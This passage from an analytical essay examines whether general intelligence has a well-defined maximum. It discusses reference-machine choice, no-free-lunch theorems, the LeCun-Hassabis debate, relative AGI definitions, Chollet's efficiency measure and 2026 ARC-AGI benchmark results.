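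The walk settles down on some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set. Müller thinks every similar attempt must fail, because one can always rename the objects that a machine's outputs describe. For example, one person might describe a box of gas by listing the particles' positions before their velocities, and another might do the reverse, and neither order is the correct one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes a related but more hopeful point, that choosing a machine amounts to choosing an encoding scheme, and it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is.

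Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate a reference machine, and be imitated by it, using short interpreters. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Their figures also suggest that the rule might not exclude the bad cases. A dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary one. The number of extra bits the ordinary machine needs to run the dogmatic one depends mainly on the complexity of the policy π, which is low for a policy like "do nothing".

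Averaging over all the universal machines doesn't remove the arbitrary choice either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that any weighted average of universal priors, taken over every universal machine, is itself a universal prior. Choosing the weights is therefore equivalent to choosing a machine.

*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) makes a more drastic suggestion, which is to use the universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. This bases the choice on something objective, though it makes the measure depend on the laws of physics. According to the same paper, Ray Solomonoff, who invented universal induction, also found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information, and he thought subjectivity was desirable.

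Another response, following Solomonoff's attitude, is to choose the prior using what we know about our world. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) argues that a universal agent should be "biased towards our world", because an unbiased one might take too long to learn how to survive, even with infinite computing power. Legg and Veness likewise thought that if a test uses a complex reference machine, the machine should resemble the real world. Genewein and colleagues allow that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest collecting data from interesting sources as a possible remedy.

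This seems the most sensible option for anyone building a test, but the measure would no longer be universal. It would give higher scores to agents suited to the world as the test's designers understand it, so the maximum would change when they learned something new and would differ between groups with different knowledge. Many philosophers would say that all priors depend on assumptions in this way. Sterkenburg takes the standard Bayesian view to be that a prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, and that nobody can justify it absolutely.

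Leike and Hutter accept that the theory is relative, and think AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a particular machine. This is the easiest position to defend. It makes "humans are close to the maximum" incomplete without a specified machine, just as "the shop is on the left" is incomplete without a specified viewpoint. Two people who use different machines can disagree about the claim without either being wrong.

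### Bennett's attempt to remove the choice

Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, attributes the problem to the idea that software can be intelligent by itself. If f1 is the software, f2 the hardware or other interpreter that runs it, and f3 the world in which it succeeds or fails, then success depends on the whole combination, f3(f2(f1)). The same file can produce good chess on one computer and nonsense on another, so a claim about the intelligence of f1 alone is subjective. Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes, who believed that an immaterial mind controls the body through the pineal gland.

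Leike and Hutter proved something slightly different. In their theorems, the weights of the environments vary. Their agents are functions from histories to actions, so any effect the hardware has on those actions is already included before anyone calculates a score. Two computers that run the same file differently count as two agents. Bennett admits that his notation is an informal analogy, and his alternative is worth examining even if his diagnosis is wrong.

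Bennett begins with the possible states of the world. A fact is the set of states in which it is true. A physical system can register only some facts, which he calls its vocabulary. A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true together. Its completions are all the statements that include it, counting itself, and its *weakness* is the number of its completions. "It is raining" is weaker than "it is raining and the shop is shut", because it rules out less.

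A policy is a statement that restricts what the system does. Many policies may fit a given set of examples of a task, and Bennett advises choosing the weakest. He cites a proof that if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest policy that fits is the most likely to work on the wider task the examples came from. He takes intelligence to mean learning from as few examples as possible. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing weak policies over simple ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 percent.

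For a fixed vocabulary, a system therefore reaches the upper bound on intelligence if it always picks the weakest correct policy. To get a bound across vocabularies, Bennett defines the *utility* of a vocabulary for a task, which is how much weaker the weakest correct policy is than the strongest. The most intelligent system combines the vocabulary that has the highest utility with the weakest correct policy in that vocabulary. Utility is highest when the vocabulary contains every fact there is.

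Bennett says no real system can have that vocabulary, because everything we can build is finite. Ten states give 1,024 facts, and each extra state doubles the number. A very large vocabulary would also make finding a policy impractical. He concludes that AGI will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed. But he also says that beyond some point a richer vocabulary increases the number of completions without changing which policies are weakest. A system might therefore fall short of the bound and generalise just as well as one that reaches it, so we can't conclude from the bound alone that AGI will be very limited.

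This doesn't remove the arbitrary choice when the vocabulary is finite. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) gives a small example with two facts: *a* is true in states 1, 2 and 4, and *b* is true in states 1, 3 and 4. With only these in the vocabulary, *a* and *b* are equally weak, with two completions each. If we add a fact that is true only in state 2, it is compatible with *a* but not with *b*, so *a* has three completions and *b* still has two. If the new fact is instead true only in state 3, *b* is weaker. The choice of vocabulary therefore determines which policy is best, much as the choice of machine did for Υ.

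Bennett responds by including every fact. He proves that every behaviour is then equally simple, because a single fact can express it, so the length of a description in some favoured language no longer matters. In the example, a and b tie again. But the tie depends on how the world divides into states. If state 2 is really two states, a is true in four states and b in three, so a is weaker. Bennett treats the states as given by the world rather than chosen, which would make the answer objective, but nobody has a list of those states.

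The other assumption is that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett defends it by saying that anything else would mean the environment favors some goals over others. But equal probabilities are still a way of weighting tasks, and they play the same role in his argument as 2^(−K) does in Legg and Hutter's. Tasks also can't be equally likely if there are infinitely many of them, because equal probabilities could not add up to 1. In a 2025 survey, *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett describes his approach as "moving the problem of interpretation outside the environment". That description seems right, because anyone applying the bound to an actual computer still has to say which facts that computer can register and which tasks it is likely to face.

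## Can any finite system be general?

Bennett treats all tasks as equally likely, and the consequences depend on what counts as a task. If every possible rule linking inputs to outputs is an equally likely task, then all learners have the same average score, which is no better than guessing. David Wolpert proved this for learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready proved a similar result for search in 1997. People often cite these "no-free-lunch" theorems as proof that general intelligence is impossible.

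### The no-free-lunch theorems

A Boolean function of two bits gives 0 or 1 for each of the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, so there are 2^4 = 16 such functions. Suppose a learner sees the answers for 00, 01 and 10 and has to guess the answer for 11. If the three answers were all 0, two functions still fit: the one that always gives 0, and AND, which gives 1 only when both bits are 1. Whatever the three answers are, exactly two functions fit them, and those two disagree about 11, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. Every learner is therefore right for eight of the 16 functions.

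Wolpert's 1996 theorem extends this to any finite sets of inputs and answers. The learner sees the correct answers for some inputs and is scored only on the others. Every learning method has the same expected score when averaged over all functions from inputs to answers, equally weighted. It is right half the time with two possible answers and a tenth of the time with ten.

The 1997 theorem is about finding a high value of an unknown function f by trying one input after another, as an engineer might tune a machine by changing its settings. Let d be the sequence of values that a search method finds in its first m tries. For any two methods a₁ and a₂,

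Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over every function f from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values. The methods may not try the same input twice, and computing time doesn't count. Every sequence of results is then equally common under both methods, so no score based on the results can separate them on average. A method that moves toward higher values does no better than one that moves toward lower values, even when the aim is to find a high one.

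Neither theorem depends on the learner being finite. An infinitely fast computer would also be right about the fourth row half the time.

### A world with regularities

The tie depends on weighting all the functions equally. Suppose the two constant functions, which give the same answer for every input, share half the weight, and the other fourteen share the other half.

| Guess for the fourth row | Success with equal weights | Success with constants favoured |
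|---|---|---|
| The more common of the three answers seen | 0.5 | 0.714 |
| Always 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The less common of the three answers seen | 0.5 | 0.286 |

A little regularity in the world is enough to make some ways of guessing better than others, and the best now reaches a maximum of 0.714.

Weighting all functions equally describes a world with almost no regularity. At most one function in 2^20, or about a million, has a description 20 bits shorter than its full table of answers. An average over all functions is therefore mostly an average over noise, where there is nothing to learn. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who objects to applying the theorem to our universe for this reason. He argues that the laws of physics make the universe a specialised environment, and that the tasks that matter in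 it are nothing like a uniform sample. The paper also quotes Lin and colleagues, who argue that neural networks succeed partly because the laws of physics tend to produce simple patterns. One such pattern is locality, which is why neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours.

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of equally weighted functions exactly when shuffling a function's values among its inputs never produces a function outside the set. Most sets of problems people care about don't meet this condition. For example, a map gives a height for each location, and shuffling the heights at random produces a map that no longer looks like any landscape on Earth.

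So the theorems rule out a learner that beats its rivals whatever the world is like, but not one that is good at nearly everything that comes up in ours. They also don't show that the regularities we have seen will continue, or that a particular learner suits them. Legg and Hutter's rule of halving a possibility's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it is an assumption about which regularities to expect.

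A program that chooses among learning methods is itself a learning method, so Yampolskiy's alternative, an AI that contains many algorithms and chooses among them, doesn't avoid the problem. In the two-bit case, such an AI still has to output 0 or 1.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two prominent figures in AI argued about this in public. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play.

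Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns from. But in theory, he wrote, a general architecture can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and human brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data) are "approximate Turing Machines". As for chess, The Decoder reports, he was more impressed that people had invented it, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

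LeCun replied with a counting argument. If the optic nerve has a million fibres, each either active or silent, then a visual task with a yes-or-no answer, such as "Is there a cat?", is a Boolean function of a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, or about 10^301,030, and so about 2^(10^301,030) functions. A brain has something like 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. At 32 bits per synapse, 3.2 × 10^15 bits describe the whole brain, so all possible brains of this size can compute at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) functions, a vanishingly small share of the total.

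The arithmetic is right, and a better estimate of the number of synapses would make no difference. But if the argument shows that people aren't general, it also shows that no physical machine can be. A device able to store any one of these functions would need about 10^301,030 bits, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

Two functions also count as different if they disagree only about one pattern of random static that nobody will ever see. Someone who takes in ten images a second for 80 years sees about 2.5 × 10^10 images. There are only 2^(2.5 × 10^10) ways to label all of those images yes or no, far fewer than the number of possible brains. The count therefore no longer shows that a brain couldn't learn all of these labelings, though it doesn't prove that one could.

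LeCun made a better argument in 2019, which Yampolskiy quotes. He imagined cutting a baby's optic nerve and inserting a device that connects the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive the same information. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex is wired for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the image. A learner without this built-in assumption would do equally well with either order. Nobody has tried this on a person, but experiments have shown a milder version of the effect. People are good at finding a short route through a set of cities. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited city.

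Hassabis could accept all of this, since he had already granted that finite systems specialise. His own claim has a different weakness, which is that a universal machine can run any program but can't necessarily learn it from data. For any computer program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the program's prediction. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor is wrong every time. So no computable learner can learn every computable sequence, even with unlimited time and memory. A person with enough paper can still carry out any program that someone explains to them, but someone has to have the program first.

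### What a mind can reach and what it can do in time

The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim for people than Hassabis does. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls them "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares them to universal machines, which can all calculate the same things given enough time and memory. He likewise argues that no alien or AI could have an idea permanently beyond human understanding. Such minds differ in speed and memory, and people can increase both with technology.

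A related argument from 2026 is that a superintelligence would surpass us only in its equipment. Faster processing, larger memories and copies that share what they learn would let a machine do more, but it would still think in the same kinds of ways as we do. On this view, there are exactly eight basic ways to resolve a conflict between what a system needs and what it has, and no amount of self-improvement could add a ninth. But a complete list of categories does not limit how well someone can use them. For example, a beginner and a grandmaster both know the six kinds of chess pieces, but the grandmaster plays far better.

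Deutsch's argument is harder to dismiss. If an AI is a computer program, then a person could in principle carry out each of its steps by hand. This may not amount to understanding, since a clerk can follow the rules for a calculation without knowing what it is for. It would also be impractical. At one step per second, a person would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to reproduce one second of work by a machine that performs 10^18 operations per second.

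It therefore helps to separate an agent's reach, meaning the tasks it could eventually do with unlimited time and memory, from its performance with fixed amounts of both. Perfect chess is within the reach of anyone who can follow the steps of the backward search. But no person has the time or paper to carry it out, and the world champion loses to a cheap computer.

Most of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis comes from mixing up these two questions. Hassabis's argument about Turing machines concerns what a system can compute at all, while LeCun's argument about chess players concerns how well it performs, so both can be right. In his reply, LeCun granted that a trained person with endless pens and paper can compute whatever a Turing machine can, but added that such a person would be horribly inefficient at most problems.

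If universality is the upper limit on reach, an ordinary laptop with extra memory has been at that limit for decades, and people may have been there for much longer. The limit would be real, but we couldn't use it to work out how far a machine could outperform us in an afternoon. Anyone who infers from Deutsch that superintelligence is impossible has to explain why a difference in speed and memory alone couldn't be enormous. To argue from chess that human minds are closed to certain ideas, one has to show that the machines' advantage comes from more than speed and memory.

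### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun argues his side at greater length in a paper he co-wrote, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). He and his co-authors deny that they confuse general with universal intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting well in all computable environments, and Hassabis's general intelligence to mean adapting to any computable task given enough time and resources. They argue that people can do neither because human memory, time and attention are finite.

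They propose three criteria for a useful definition of AGI. It must set a goal that is feasible, at least in theory; be consistent, so that anything it calls general really is general; and be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They argue that Legg and Hutter's definition fails the first criterion because no finite system can be strong in every computable environment, and that definitions based on matching people fail the second because people are specialised. They fault OpenAI's definition, based on "most economically valuable work", for covering only some tasks and for requiring an ever-growing list of tests.

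The first verdict seems wrong. Υ is a measure, and an agent can have a score, even the highest one, without being strong everywhere. In the three-environment example, the agent with the highest score got nothing in two of them. Goldfeder and colleagues also restate no-free-lunch in terms of energy: if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. This is a separate argument, because the no-free-lunch theorems hold however much energy a learner has. The energy argument assumes that the shares are roughly equal and that work on one task doesn't help with another. A system could instead put half its energy into the most important task, a quarter into the next and so on, and reuse what it learned.

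The consistency criterion is mostly about the word "general", and it uses the word more strictly than people usually do. A general store, for example, doesn't have to sell everything. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this objection and answer that how a field words its goal matters because it affects what people try to build. They have a point, because a field that takes people as its model of generality may overlook useful tasks that no person can do.

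The proposed replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. SAI is measured by how fast a system learns new skills. Like Chollet's measure of intelligence, this emphasizes how a system learns rather than what it knows, but it doesn't use human ability as the benchmark.

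The third criterion is a problem for SAI. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined and say the choice of definition hardly affects their argument, but it does affect the measurement. Suppose one system learns a new language in an hour and a new surgical technique in a year, and another does the reverse. We can't rank them by speed until we decide how much each skill is worth. So SAI needs a weighted set of tasks as much as Υ does, and without one it has no definite maximum.

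They also argue that specialised systems outperform general ones. Their motto is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. They cite AlphaFold, the DeepMind system built to predict protein structures, and warn that training one model on conflicting tasks can harm its performance. But they acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, and that a broad system could match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each problem to the right one. This last concession greatly weakens their case, because if an agent is a rule from histories to actions, a collection of specialists with a good dispatcher is a single, very general agent. How much structure useful tasks share is then an engineering question, which we can't answer from no-free-lunch theorems or the size of the space of functions.

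### AGI relative to a set of tasks

A definition can avoid much of this dispute by stating its tasks and budget openly. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, writes

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B),

which means that agent A counts as an AGI relative to a family of tasks T, a distribution μ that gives each task a weight, a performance measure Π and a resource budget B. The budget covers computing power, memory, training samples, time and the use of tools. The result is a yes or no, and a "yes" requires the agent to satisfy nine axioms. Five concern breadth, learning within a task, transfer between tasks, combining tasks, and robustness. The other four concern autonomy, tool use, well-calibrated confidence and respect for constraints.

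The breadth axiom is typical. It requires that

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where τ is a task drawn at random from μ. With θ = 0.7 and δ = 0.05, the agent must score at least 0.7 on tasks that make up 95 percent of the weight. Nothing in the formula requires those tasks to be varied. If μ contains only chess problems, a chess program can have breadth.

Majumdar uses this to prove that generality is relative. If an agent does well on one task and badly on another, it passes the breadth axiom when all the weight is on the first task and fails when all the weight is on the second. This is correct but unsurprising. He concludes that a forecast of when AGI will arrive has no formal meaning unless it specifies the tasks. That rule is too strict for ordinary speech, because a forecast that is vague about μ can still have a definite meaning if the answer would be the same for any reasonable choice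 of μ.

His result on fragility is more ambitious. He claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can turn an AGI into a non-AGI, provided there is at least one task it fails. To prove this, he moves a share η of the weight from the existing tasks to the failed one. But his theorem requires η to be larger than δ, the failure rate that the axiom allows, so "arbitrarily small" doesn't follow. If an agent fails on 1 percent of the weight and the axiom allows 5, more than 4 percent of the weight has to be moved before the agent stops being an AGI. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the agent is exactly at the limit.

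Even then, the agent's average performance hardly changes. If scores run from 0 to 1, moving 4 percent of the weight can change the average by at most 0.04. The sudden drop comes from the pass mark, just as one question can decide whether a student passes an exam. His theorem that universal robustness is impossible has a similar problem. He argues that any loss of performance on a set of tasks with positive weight violates the robustness axiom. But the axiom allows some failures, so the theorem holds only if the tolerated failure rate is zero.

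Majumdar also claims to show that transfer is bounded, so that finite resources rule out unlimited generalisation from one family of tasks to another. The theorem behind this compares an agent's average score on n training tasks with its expected score on new tasks from the same distribution. The expected gap between them is at most

√(2I / n),

where I measures how much information the trained agent carries about the particular tasks it trained on. With I = 50 and n = 10,000, the gap is at most 0.1, and with a million tasks it is at most 0.01.

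This guarantee is useful, but it only covers how misleading training scores can be. A student who has memorised the answers to past exam papers will do better on those than on the real exam, and the formula limits how large that difference can be. It doesn't limit how much the student's knowledge will help with a different subject. Majumdar infers that if I is small, good training results can't reliably establish broad transfer. But the formula suggests that, at least within one distribution, the less an agent has memorised, the closer its training score is to its true score.

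His remaining argument against an absolute notion of AGI is that an agent's lowest average score over all possible task distributions equals its score on its worst task. This rules out passing under every distribution only if the agent fails some task. In Hutter's tic-tac-toe world, a perfect player would pass however the tasks were weighted, so a finite system can be fully general there. For a richer family of tasks, whether any agent could do the same depends on the difficulty of the tasks and the size of the budget, and the axioms specify neither.

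## If intelligence is efficiency at learning, are humans already near the maximum?

Υ scores what an agent achieves, wherever its knowledge came from. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects that a developer can give a system almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. His example is a table that stores good actions for a huge number of video-game situations and responds to each new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, the table can master any video game, but it is nearly useless in a game it has no data for.

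Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gets out of what it already knows and what it experiences. If two people start with the same knowledge of chess, and one reaches a given level after 50 games and the other after 500, the first is more intelligent by this definition. He intends it to be useful for building and testing AI, and doesn't present it as the only valid definition.

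### The formula

Chollet separates the learner from the programs it produces. The learner studies a task and writes a program for it, and the program then takes the test alone. With slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a learner L is

I(L) = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)].

The set of tasks is the *scope*. For each task, θ is the skill level that counts as solving it, and ω is the value someone places on reaching that level. A *curriculum*, C, is the series of situations, responses and feedback that the learner goes through, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the learner up to θ, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.

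The other three terms depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, and let K(S | x) be the number of bits needed to produce S given x.

- *Priors*, P = [K(S) − K(S | L₀)] / K(S), where L₀ is the learner before training. This is the share of the solution that the learner starts with. If S is 100 bits long and someone with access to L₀ needs only 80 more bits to write it, P is 0.2.
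- *Experience*, E = Σ [K(S | Lₜ) − K(S | Lₜ, dₜ)] / K(S), where Lₜ is the learner at step t and dₜ is the data it receives at that step. This adds up the relevant information that is new to the learner. A repeated lesson adds nothing if the learner absorbed it the first time, but counts again if it didn't.
- *Generalization difficulty*, GD = K(S | S′, L₀) / K(S), where S′ is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. This is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both S′ and the untrained learner.

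Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line, showing that the simplest rule that fits the training examples can leave out information needed for new cases. The training examples are −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". The rule "true if above zero" is short and fits both. But if the test point is −0.1 and the right answer is "true", the short rule fails, while a longer program that copies the label of the nearest known point succeeds.

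Block's giant table of answers could score highly on Υ, but it scores almost zero on this measure because the answers are already in L₀, which makes GD close to zero.

### What replaces the formula in practice

Nobody can calculate P, E or GD exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable. We also don't know the shortest solution to most tasks. No calculation could settle the value ω, because it depends on how much we value one scope over another, which Chollet calls "entirely subjective".

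He therefore built a test meant to hold these quantities steady without measuring them. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1) has 1,000 puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three input grids with their outputs, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The small number of examples limits experience. To limit priors, the puzzles rely only on Core Knowledge, a set of assumptions about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry that some psychologists think people are born with. The puzzles are new, and some are secret, which is meant to prevent anyone from preparing the answers.

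ARC's score is the share of puzzles solved, with three attempts allowed for each. Chollet acknowledged that ARC doesn't quantify generalization, and he hoped to estimate each puzzle's difficulty later from how well people did on it. So ARC measures skill under controlled conditions. Someone who gets around the controls, for example by generating millions of similar puzzles for training, can raise a system's score without making it a more efficient learner.

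### Why a ratio can have a ceiling

In a guessing game, one player picks a number from 1 to 1,000 and the other finds it by asking yes-or-no questions. Halving the range each time takes at most ten questions. No strategy can guarantee success with nine, because nine answers can distinguish only 512 numbers. A player can learn to handle ever larger ranges, so skill in this sense has no maximum, but each range has a minimum number of questions needed to guarantee success. A player who needs eleven questions for 1,000 numbers can save only one, so nobody can be ten times as efficient as that player.

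Chollet's ratio has a similar ceiling if we assume the learner ends up with S itself. All the information in S must then have come from priors or experience, so P + E is at least 1, to within a few bits. GD is at most 1, so GD / (P + E) is at most about 1.

In the earlier example of the 100-bit solution, with 20 bits built in and a GD of 0.5, a perfect learner absorbs the other 80 bits the first time it sees them. Its P + E is 0.2 + 0.8, so its ratio is 0.5. A learner that has to see everything four times has a P + E of 0.2 + 3.2 and a ratio of about 0.15. Better learning can therefore improve the second learner's ratio by at most a factor of 3.4.

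The assumption matters because Chollet requires only a program that works. A learner might start with a longer program that also works but has little in common with S. The formula would then count almost no priors, and the ratio could rise far above 1. This looks like a loophole in the formula, since a learner that starts with a solution hasn't learned anything.

Some efficiencies have no ceiling. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes another ratio, called intelligence density:

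log N / C.

N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce, meaning that one output doesn't help predict another. C is the length of the system's full description in bits. A simple logic gate has two outputs and takes about 4 bits to describe, so its density is 0.25. A single-digit multiplication table has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is about 0.01. Extending the table to 10,000 entries lowers the density to about 0.0002. Choi gets a density of roughly 10^(−400) for a version of Block's table that covers every 100-word conversation.

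By contrast, a program that multiplies numbers of any length has a description that stays the same size as the number of possible products grows. If the program is 1,000 bits long, its density is 1 when log N is 1,000, and 1,000 when log N is a million. Choi says that a system *knows* a subject if its density grows without limit. Density still has a maximum for problems of a fixed size, because N is finite and C can't be smaller than the shortest working program. There is no maximum across all sizes, since even a program simple enough for a first-year computing course can exceed any given density.

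Another difference between the ratios is that Choi counts a program's knowledge as its own, even if somebody else wrote the program, while Chollet treats a finished program as a product of intelligence, with no intelligence of its own. Choi's ratio therefore can't show whether people are efficient learners, because it doesn't account for how a system got its knowledge.

### The ideal predictor

The usual candidate for a perfect learner is Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a limit on its total error. Suppose a source μ produces a sequence of bits. Let μₜ be the true probability that bit t is a 1, given the earlier bits, and let mₜ be the predictor's estimate. Then

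Σ expected (mₜ − μₜ)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

For example, if the true probability is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.5, that step adds 0.04 to the total. Since ln 2 / 2 is about 0.347, the total for a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits is at most about 347, even if the sequence never ends. On average, no more than about 34,700 estimates can be off by 0.1 or more.

This limits the errors of one particular predictor. Other learners may do better on a given source, and a learner with the right source built in makes no errors. To rule out such luck, suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and then repeats the same results forever. During the first round, no method can do better on average than an estimate of one half, which adds 0.25 to the total per toss. So any learner's total, averaged over all possible results, is at least 250. Solomonoff's bound is about 347, plus a little for the instruction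 to repeat. No learner, however intelligent, can guarantee a total more than about 30 percent below that bound here.

This is good evidence that learning from data has an optimum. It is much weaker evidence about the best learner anyone could build, because Solomonoff induction isn't computable and the bound doesn't show how close a computable method can come. K(μ) also depends on the choice of universal machine, and the bound covers only prediction, not action. The bound measures error as distance from the true probabilities, so even a predictor that knows them exactly will guess about half of fair coin tosses wrong.

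The bound doesn't show where people fall on the scale either. Finding out would require measuring a person's total error on sources of known complexity, starting from known priors.

### A taller tower or a rounder ball

Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a 2026 post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and says people are wrong to think of it as an unbounded quantity like height. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further improvement is marginal. The player who needs eleven questions likewise has little room to improve.

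Towell takes Chollet to be claiming that human intelligence is already quite close to the maximum. As evidence, he cites the fact that people solve about 85 percent of ARC puzzles from a few examples, while AI systems with far more data and computing power did significantly worse. That comparison is now out of date, and it was never strong evidence that humans are near the maximum. In the number game, a player who needs 60 questions easily beats one who needs 500, but still uses far more than the minimum of ten.

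Chollet treats speed, working memory and perfect recall as separate from the ratio, and thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools. His 2019 formula omits computing time, energy and risk, though he listed them in the same paper as possible additions. By this definition, a machine that learns as much as a person from each example, but a million times faster, would be no more intelligent. It could still do a great deal more, so even if humans are near the maximum, that doesn't settle the argument over intelligence explosions.

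In 2019 Chollet wrote that there was no *a priori* reason to take human efficiency as an upper bound. He also thought people might build systems that generalize better than humans, or over a broader scope. Humans could be near a limit without being at it, so he hasn't necessarily contradicted himself, but the new claim needs evidence that the old one didn't.

Towell accepts that human learning is efficient, but only in a niche. People can consciously hold about seven items in mind at once, so they have to simplify, which works well for keeping track of a few companions or planning a few steps with a tool. He argues that human learning is close to the maximum on the kinds of problems evolution tested and far from it on others. He says the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees this, but it doesn't, because the theorem isn't about our world in particular. His objection is reasonable without it. Chollet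 himself wrote in 2019 that human intellect isn't adapted to most conceivable tasks, and that people can handle puzzles in two or three dimensions but not in four.

In Chollet's formula, people get zero for any task in the scope that they can't learn, because no curriculum brings them up to the skill threshold θ. He recommends comparing systems only on tasks they can all learn, which removes these zeros. So humans may be near the maximum on tasks that people can learn, but not on a broader set that includes tasks they can't.

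Towell's other objection is that a notebook stores information but doesn't widen working memory. Someone who writes down 500 variables still has to think about them seven at a time, and Towell says this makes patterns involving all 500 invisible. That claim is too strong. No group of seven switches shows whether an odd number of 500 switches are on, but anyone can find out by walking along the row and keeping a tally. Towell may have a point about discovering unknown patterns of this kind, which is usually harder than checking known ones.

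His main example is AlphaFold, because a protein's structure depends on thousands of interacting parts. People had tried to predict these structures for decades, using supercomputers, without solving the problem. AlphaFold shows that a machine can reach a skill people can't, but it learned from a large collection of structures already worked out in laboratories. That much experience lowers its score on Chollet's ratio, so AlphaFold isn't clear evidence of more efficient learning.

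Hutter doubts that humans are near the top, but he is judging intelligence by the ability to achieve goals, where speed and memory count in full. He and Chollet could therefore both be right. Hutter's progression from worms to dogs to humans doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning more from the same evidence and how much came from bigger memories and better senses.

### What the ARC scores show

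The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs a series of ARC tests. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format as the original but harder puzzles. People take about five minutes on each, compared with 30 seconds on the original. According to the Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), more than 400 untrained people took part in testing to make sure every puzzle was solvable. A full score therefore means solving every puzzle that at least one person in a large group could solve, which one ordinary person might not manage.

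*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition score on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in December 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard in twelve hours, using four graphics processors and no internet connection. These scores are shares of puzzles solved, so they don't show how efficiently a system learned.

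ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closer to measuring efficiency. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid, and the player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player uses. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official formula for each completed level as

min(1.15, (h / a)²),

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is a human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25 percent and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and no game can contribute more than 100 percent.

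Ten members of the public play each game for the first time, and the human baseline, h, is roughly the median among those who finish the level. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains a score of 100 percent as matching or beating this baseline on every level. That is nearly right, though an agent can offset a slightly wasteful level by beating the baseline on another.

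The results below are from the Foundation, Zeng and colleagues, and Faisal. In the standard setup, a model carries only the notes it writes into the next move, while the other setup preserves its reasoning between moves.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
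| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

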